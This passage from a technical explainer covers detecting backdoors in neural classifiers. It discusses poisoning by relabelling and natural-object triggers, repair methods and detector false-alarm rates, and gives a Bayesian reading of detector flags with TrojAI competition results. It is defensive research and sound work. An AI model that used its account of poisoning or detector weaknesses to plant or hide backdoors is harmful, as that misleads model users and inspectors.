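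A trigger can also fail to transfer when there was no attack, because it depends on a quirk of one network or dataset. The coloured patches that misled the skin-lesion classifier would probably have little effect on a model from a clinic that never used them. A trigger's failure on other models therefore suggests that it depends on something specific to the suspect model or its data, which could be the result of an attack or an accident.

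### Looking through the training data

A developer who faces an accusation may inspect the training data, and the quickest check is to count the images in each class. A large imbalance supports the innocent explanation for a large margin, but heavy poisoning also skews the counts. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) point out that if an attacker relabels 20% of a balanced ten-class dataset, the target class ends up with about 28% of the labels, which is enough to identify it without a detector.

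Smaller attacks are harder to see. If an attacker adds 500 pictures to one CIFAR-10 class, that class's share of the data rises from 10% to 10.9%. This would be obvious in a dataset that should have exactly 5,000 pictures per class, but not in one whose classes already vary in size. A clean-label attack needn't change the counts at all.

An inspector of the training data can search for a repeated pattern. A noise patch is easy to recognise as tampering, but an everyday object is not. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* presents collections of photographs in which everyday objects are the triggers. Models trained on these collections learned the backdoor well and lost little clean accuracy. Nobody had edited the photographs, so an inspector would have to notice that their labels were wrong.

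Class imbalance makes a data search less reliable and attacks easier. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) poisoned imbalanced versions of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST by relabelling pictures from rare classes as the most common class. With the same number of poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded more often as the imbalance grew. Severe imbalance may therefore be an innocent cause of a detection, but it also helps an attacker.

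The table shows how two existing checks performed on data with one common and nine rare classes. Activation clustering looks for classes whose examples form separate groups in the network's internal values. SCALE-UP looks for pictures whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are multiplied.

| Common class to rare class | Activation clustering: poisoned pictures found | Activation clustering: clean pictures flagged | SCALE-UP: poisoned pictures found | SCALE-UP: clean pictures flagged |
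|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 61.8% | 10.4% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 57.2% | 8.9% | 100% | 56.8% |
| 100 to 1 | 31.5% | 0.8% | 100% | 84.3% |
| 200 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Activation clustering gradually stopped detecting the poison, while SCALE-UP first flagged most of the clean images and then almost nothing. Lin and colleagues explain that many checks rely on class-wide or dataset-wide statistics, and that the common class dominates these statistics.

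Their own method, randomized probability perturbation, judges each picture separately. They briefly train a network on the suspect data, add random noise to each picture several times, and measure how much the network's probabilities change. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability of class $y$ for picture $x$, and $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_m$ are the noise patterns, the score is

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_y\big|p_y(x)-p_y(x+\varepsilon_j)\big|.$$

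A poisoned picture tends to have a low score, because a trigger usually keeps working when the picture is noisy. The inspector sets the threshold using pictures known to be clean. For example, with 99 such pictures, the inspector could flag any picture that scores no higher than the fifth lowest. A new clean picture from the same source then has a 5% chance of being flagged, whatever the distribution of the scores.

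This certified limit on false alarms also holds for imbalanced data if the 99 pictures come from the same imbalanced source. Lin and colleagues also derive a condition under which the method is guaranteed to detect a poisoned picture. The method assumes that the briefly trained network has already learned the trigger. In experiments on five image datasets with ten attacks, it detected poisoned pictures more accurately than twelve existing defences.

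The guarantee applies to single pictures, so it doesn't settle whether an attack took place. In a clean dataset of 50,000 pictures, a 5% limit would lead to about 2,500 false alarms. With only 99 reference pictures, the actual false alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%, a difference of 2,000 pictures, so 500 poisoned pictures would not noticeably change the number flagged. The inspector has to check whether the flagged pictures share a pattern and have wrong labels.

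The 5% limit also applies to the average over all clean pictures, so the method could flag every picture in a class that makes up 1% of the data and still meet it. This might happen to a class of nearly identical red trucks, because the network's answers for them could be almost as steady as for pictures with a trigger.

The inspector can retrain the model without the suspicious pictures. If the pictures carried a planted trigger, the trigger should stop working while clean accuracy hardly changes. If they were just unusual, such as pictures of a rare dog breed, the new model should get worse at recognising that breed. The inspector should also retrain after removing the same number of random pictures from the class, because removing any pictures makes the class less common and might shrink its margin.

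Retraining without the sticker can't show whether an attacker planted it or it got into the data by accident, because removing it breaks the link between the sticker and "truck" in both cases. But retraining can help check whether the developer has handed over the real training data. If models trained on all of that data with the stated settings never show the large "truck" margin, the data or the settings probably differ from those used for the published model.

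### Whether repair reveals the cause

In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues tested their expectation that planted backdoors are easier to remove than natural ones. They reconstructed a trigger for each of five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. They then added the trigger to pictures of the source class, kept the correct labels, and trained the classifier further on these pictures to teach it to ignore the trigger. They repeated this while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit, then measured how large a trigger had to be to work.

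| | Clean models, natural triggers | Backdoored models, planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Average trigger size before repair | 25.8 | 19 |
| Average trigger size after repair | 60.2 | 97 |
| Average accuracy before repair | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Average accuracy after repair | 85.9% | 85.4% |

Planted triggers had to become about five times as large, and natural ones a little more than twice as large. Repair also lowered the clean models' accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the backdoored ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are averages over five models, and an inspector has only one model to judge. Liu and colleagues describe the experiment as a first look and doubt that trigger size is a good measure for more complex backdoors.

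Other experiments suggest that natural backdoors are easy to remove. Tao and colleagues searched normally trained models for triggers, then retrained the models against the triggers they found. This removed the natural backdoors they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Chen and colleagues found that code models can also unlearn natural triggers once a detector has found them. Easy removal is therefore weak evidence of an attack. If a trigger is hard to remove, the two classes may really be alike, or the detector may have reconstructed the wrong trigger.

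Teaching a model to ignore one pattern is the wrong repair for class imbalance because it leaves the class sizes uneven. Activation clipping that preserves the logits also leaves them uneven.

Repair can also be a precaution when the cause is unclear, so it matters how much it harms a clean model. Arazzi and Nocera measured this for a repair method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They first train an adapter towards each class, once with real pictures and once with synthetic ones. If the network already has a shortcut to a class, a small change in line with its existing weights should be enough to steer inputs to it. They treat a class as suspicious if both runs single it out.

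Arazzi and Nocera ran the whole procedure on 48 clean models. It raised 12 false alarms, 10 among the 24 models with ten classes and 2 among the 24 with 43 or 100 classes. They explain that each attempt yields a shortlist of classes, and two shortlists are more likely to overlap when there are fewer classes. Coincidence could account for most of the alarms, since two shortlists of two randomly picked classes would overlap 38% of the time with ten classes, 9% with 43 and 4% with 100.

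After a false alarm, the procedure searched for a trigger and trained an adapter to counter it. This lowered the accuracy of the 12 models by 2.7 points on average and 4.7 at most. The maximum is only limited evidence that the repair does little harm, because the procedure discards any repaired version that is more than 5 points worse than the original. The discard rule is still a sensible safeguard, and any inspector with enough clean test pictures can use it.

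Two older repair methods, which retrain the whole network, lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average, and one model fell below 10%. In the 2023 experiments by Wang and colleagues, six repair methods lowered the accuracy of clean classifiers by only about 1 to 4 points. The harm evidently depends heavily on the method and its setup, so an inspector should measure accuracy before and after any repair.

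Arazzi and Nocera also propose using repair to find the true target among several suspicious classes. They repair each class in turn and keep the repair that stops the attack. In one test, repairing the true target lowered attack success by 54 points, while repairing three other classes had no effect. But measuring attack success normally requires the attacker's trigger, which the inspector doesn't have. A reconstructed trigger is a poor substitute, because a natural trigger also stops working once the model is trained to ignore it.

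## How often clean models are flagged, and what a flag is worth

Training reference models or searching a dataset takes a lot of work, so an inspector will usually do either only after a detector flags a class. How much suspicion the flag justifies depends on how often the detector flags clean models, how often it flags backdoored ones, and how common backdoors are.

### Detectors compared on clean models alone

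Wang and colleagues ran MM-BD and several other detectors on 100 clean classifiers for four image datasets. The table shows how many each detector flagged. PT-RED, by Xiang and colleagues, searches for the smallest change that turns one class into another. TABOR and TND search for triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, but with extra constraints on the trigger's shape or colour.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (30 models) | CIFAR-100 (30) | TinyImageNet (10) | GTSRB (30) | All (100) |
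|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| ABS | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| PT-RED | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Neural Cleanse | 13 | 14 | 7 | 10 | 44 |
| TABOR | 9 | 17 | 6 | 13 | 45 |
| TND | 15 | 22 | 5 | 12 | 54 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 13 of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, and MM-BD flagged 4. META, which learns from example networks with and without backdoors, flagged 8. Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds of the detectors other than MM-BD for best performance, so poor settings are not an obvious explanation for the gap.

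ABS did almost as well as MM-BD on clean models but missed more attacks. It found only 27% of the chessboard backdoors with a single source class, compared with 87% for MM-BD. A detector that never flagged a model would make no false detections, so results on clean models mean little without the detection rate.

Yang and colleagues later ran some of the same detectors on new clean models, along with UNICORN, a newer detector that also estimates how the attacker applies the trigger. The next table shows the share of clean runs that each detector flagged.

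| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 38% | 90% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | not tested |

The published version of BTI-DBF, another newer detector, flagged every clean model because it always reports whichever class the model predicts most often during the detector's test. Yang and colleagues added a rule to flag a model only if all the predictions fell into one class. The detector then stopped flagging 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 runs but still flagged every clean GTSRB run.

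A detector's false detection rate depends on its settings and on the models it is tested on. Neural Cleanse flagged 43% of clean CIFAR-10 classifiers in one test and 28% in another, both with ten images per class. ABS flagged 2 of 30 clean models (7%) in one test but 39% in one TrojAI search.

The percentages in the retest also look more precise than they are. The 50 clean runs per dataset come from ten models, each tested with five random seeds. Five runs on one model give less information than one run on each of five models, because a class with unusually strong features will probably stand out every time. MM-BD's seven false detections on CIFAR-10 could have come from as few as two models or as many as seven.

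Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same model, 50 runs are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{50}{1+4\rho}$$

independent models. With no correlation, the standard error of the 14% rate is 4.9 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, the runs are worth about 17 models and the standard error is 8.5 points. If every model gives the same result each time, they are worth only ten, and the standard error is 11 points.

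### What a stricter threshold costs

An inspector can reduce false detections by requiring a smaller p-value. Wang and colleagues report how this affected MM-BD on all their CIFAR-10 models.

| p-value threshold | Clean models flagged | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

The 91.3% matches the main results, in which MM-BD found 274 of 300 backdoors. The 11.3% does not quite match, because 4 false detections in 30 models make 13.3%, and no whole number of models out of 30 makes 11.3%. The difference is small, but with only 30 models, one more or one fewer false detection changes the rate by more than three points.

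Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed every false detection among the 30 clean models and lost 27 of the 274 backdoors. Zero false detections in 30 models rules out only rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence, because at a rate of 9.5% all 30 would still pass 5% of the time ($0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$). This limit is too low if the threshold was picked after seeing how the same 30 models scored.

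The table also gives evidence that the p-values are too small. If they were accurate, a threshold of 0.05 would flag 5% of clean models on average, and it would flag four or more out of 30 about 6% of the time, so the main result could be due to chance. The row for 0.02 is harder to explain by chance. It implies that three or four clean models had p-values below 0.02, when the expected number is less than one and the probability of three or more is only about 2%.

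Wang and colleagues attribute the false detections to the small number of classes, and MM-BD made none on their two datasets with 100 and 200 classes. But in the retest, MM-BD flagged 22% of clean runs on TinyImageNet with 40 classes and 24% on GTSRB with 43, which suggests that the number of classes is not the whole explanation.

### From a flag to a probability

A false detection rate of 11.3% does not mean that a flagged model has an 88.7% chance of containing a backdoor. That chance also depends on the base rate, the share of all models that have a backdoor. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false detection rate, Bayes' theorem gives

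$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 100 downloadable classifiers has a backdoor. Out of 10,000 classifiers, MM-BD at a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 91 of the 100 with a backdoor and about 1,119 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 91 of the 1,210 flagged classifiers, or 7.5%, would have a backdoor.

For the company with the suspicious "truck" class, the flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 7.5%. That may be enough reason to choose another classifier if an equally good one is available, but it is far too little to justify accusing the publisher. A pass lowers the probability from 1% to 0.1%, since about 9 of the roughly 8,790 classifiers that pass have a backdoor.

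At the threshold of 0.005, 30 clean models are too few to determine how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. If the true false detection rate is 0.5%, as the threshold is meant to ensure, the chance is 62%. If the rate is 9.5%, about the highest consistent with the data, the chance is 8%. Testing more clean models would narrow this range much more than testing more attacks.

The value of a flag also depends on the kind of attack in use. In the retest, MM-BD found 32% of the weakly poisoned chessboard backdoors with one source class and flagged 14% of clean runs. If all backdoors were like these, a flag would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only 2.3%, or to 16% with the orthogonalisation penalty. The value of a pass can also depend on the dataset. With 1% poison, MM-BD found none of the Bpp backdoors on CIFAR-10, so a pass there would be no evidence against that attack,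 but it found 62% of them on TinyImageNet and all of them on GTSRB.

### When a second test helps

Odds make the effect of further tests easier to see. A base rate of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio $d/f$, which is 0.913/0.113, or about 8.1. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, a flag from it multiplies the odds by about 8.1 again.

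| Share of models with a backdoor | Probability after one flag | Probability after two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 40% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 88% |
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 98% |

If the second test doesn't flag the model, the probability of a backdoor in the 1 in 100 case falls from 7.5% to 0.8%, slightly below the initial 1%.

Independence matters because the second likelihood ratio applies only to models that the first test has already flagged. Writing $B$ for a backdoored model, $C$ for a clean one and $F_1$, $F_2$ for the two flags, the exact rule is

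$$\frac{P(B\mid F_1,F_2)}{P(C\mid F_1,F_2)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(F_1\mid B)}{P(F_1\mid C)}\times\frac{P(F_2\mid F_1,B)}{P(F_2\mid F_1,C)}.$$

Suppose the second test flags 11.3% of clean models in general but half of the clean models that the first test flags, perhaps because both respond to the same strong natural feature. The last ratio is then 0.913/0.5, or 1.8, and the probability rises only from 7.5% to 13%. If the two tests always agree, the second flag does not raise the probability.

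Running MM-BD again with new random starting pictures is therefore a poor second test. It can show that the first result depended on the starting pictures, but a clean class with a truly large margin will stand out again. Another detector that looks for outlying classes is better, though severe class imbalance might mislead both. The training data or a comparison with reference models provides a different kind of evidence, which is less likely to fail for the same reason.

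An inspector also has to decide in advance how to combine the results. Treating a model as suspicious if either test flags it finds more backdoors but adds up the false detections. With two independent tests like MM-BD, a flag under this rule would mean a 4.5% chance of a backdoor, less than a flag from one test alone. Wang and colleagues tried the rule with PT-RED and ABS, which look for different kinds of trigger. The pair found about as many backdoors as MM-BD but passed only 66.7% of clean CIFAR-10 models, compared with 76.7% for PT-RED alone and 93.3% for ABS alone. (These figures cannot all come from the same runs, because separate counts of 7 and 2 flagged models cannot add up to 10.)

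### Whether detectors make the same mistakes

The TrojAI competition offers some evidence on whether different detectors make the same errors, because many teams tested the same models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compared the scores that different entries gave each model. In the first four rounds, which used image classifiers, the average correlation between two entries ranged from 0.71 to 0.87.

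Much of this apparently strong dependence could come from the detectors being right. Half of the models had backdoors, and two good detectors will both give those models high scores. If two yes-or-no tests each classify 90% of such models correctly, with fully independent errors, their results have a correlation of 0.64. At 95%, the correlation is 0.81. Some entries were also versions of the same team's detector.

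The clean models that several teams misjudged are more informative. Reese and colleagues took each team's best entry and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams got wrong. In most of the first twelve rounds, these were 4% to 14% of the clean models. The researchers then compared these models' settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size.

The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. In round 4, this was the only setting that clearly distinguished them. The organisers had introduced adversarial training to suppress natural triggers, but it may have made some clean models harder to judge. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Shared causes like these make it wrong to multiply likelihood ratios. The patterns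 did not appear in every round, though, and many models with the same settings were judged correctly.

Combining detectors still helped in some cases. Reese and colleagues fitted formulas that combined the scores of many entries into one, then tested them on held-out models. They measured performance by cross-entropy, where lower is better and answering "50%" for every model gives 0.69. In round 3, one formula scored 0.17 on the held-out models, compared with 0.29 for the best single entry. In round 2, the same kind of formula scored 0.27 on the models used to fit it but 0.72 on the held-out models, which is worse than answering "50%" every time.

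In a separate analysis of two rounds, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from one team. This would be expected if different methods make partly different mistakes. But the gain has to be measured on new models, because a combination can also overfit.

### Why benchmarks make a flag look more reliable

Most benchmarks contain a far higher share of backdoored models than an inspector is likely to meet. The CIFAR-10 tests of MM-BD used 300 backdoored classifiers and 30 clean ones. MM-BD flagged 274 of the backdoored classifiers and 4 of the clean ones, so almost 99% of its flags were correct. If only 1 in 100 models were backdoored, fewer than 8% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. The share of flags that are correct therefore depends on how common backdoors are among the inspected models, even though the share of clean models flagged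 does not.

A small group of clean models also gives a poor estimate of a low false-detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than 1% of clean models, a researcher would need to test it on about 300 of them and get no false detections. A test on 30 can reveal a high false-detection rate, but it can't confirm a rate that low.

The clean models are also too much alike. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained every model with the same architecture, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Yang and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed. Finding 4 false detections in 30 models is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 31%, but this range only accounts for chance differences between models trained in the same way. It doesn't apply to a classifier whose publisher trained it differently, and a lower learning rate alone has caused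 false alarms elsewhere.

Of the datasets in these tests, only GTSRB has strongly unequal classes. Real data are often imbalanced, and MM-BD made false detections when Wang and colleagues increased the imbalance enough. A false detection rate measured on balanced data is therefore probably too low for a medical or fraud classifier. Rates measured on TrojAI could instead be too high, because its artificial traffic signs may have produced more natural triggers than photographs would.

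Results also vary with the model's architecture, especially for detectors that learn from examples. *ArcGen* tested earlier detectors of this kind, including META, on traffic-sign models. When the models used the simple architecture from the detectors' training, the probability of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one was above 0.9. For MobileNetV2, a different architecture, it was between 0.47 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

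That paper's detector processes a suspect model's outputs so that models with similar backdoors look alike whatever their architecture. In an evaluation with 16,896 models, it improved on existing methods by up to 42.5% on architectures absent from its training. MM-BD needs no training examples, but its results in the same study also ranged from chance level to 0.94, depending on the architecture. The learned detector needs only a model's outputs, while MM-BD needs the weights, but to use the learned detector, the inspector has to train many clean and backdoored models on similar data.

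These ranking probabilities, which researchers call the AUC, do not determine how many clean models a detector flags. Suppose one detector ranks 80% of backdoored models above every clean model and scatters the rest at random among the clean ones. Its AUC is 0.9, and with a high threshold it finds 80% of backdoors without flagging any clean models. A second detector ranks 80% of clean models below every backdoored one and scatters the other 20% at random among the backdoored ones. Its AUC is also 0.9, but to find 80% of backdoors it must flag 16% of clean models. If 1 in 100 models is backdoored, every flag from the first detector is right, but only about 5% of flags from the second are.

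TrojAI made AUC its main measure because teams were spending so much effort adjusting the probabilities their detectors reported. This was a sensible way to rank detectors, but someone who has to act on one flag needs to know the false detection rate at a stated threshold.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

After several years of competition, Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection feasible but not simple. Two approaches worked best. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful, especially for larger models, but needed a lot of computation. Statistical analysis of a model's weights was much faster and worked well on small models when reference models were available, but became less effective as models grew.

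Detectors were often tuned too closely to one round of the competition. Many coped well with a change of architecture or dataset but were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Moving a method from images to text took substantial work. The entry conditions also favoured strong backdoors. In one round with language models, four detectors perfectly separated the clean official models from the backdoored ones, but their performance varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers and was close to guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference.

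The report's chapters do not entirely agree on natural backdoors. One describes an experiment in which Reese and colleagues tested the traffic-sign models of round 11. They searched for small patches on the signs, similar in size to the planted triggers, making five attempts per model. Excluding rediscovered planted triggers, no patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the competition's results.

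The final chapter, by contrast, describes false detections as a persistent challenge, often caused by natural weaknesses in clean models. It says the programme overcame this difficulty, but it also lists reliably telling natural weaknesses from planted backdoors as a problem for future research.

The choice of round may explain part of the disagreement. In round 11, only 1 of 108 clean models misled at least half of the teams, compared with 36 of 252 in round 5 and 22 of 216 in round 9. An experiment on models that rarely caused false detections cannot show what caused false detections in other rounds. An inspector also can't fully rely on the gap between 80% and nearly 100%, because a real attacker may accept a trigger that works only some of the time.
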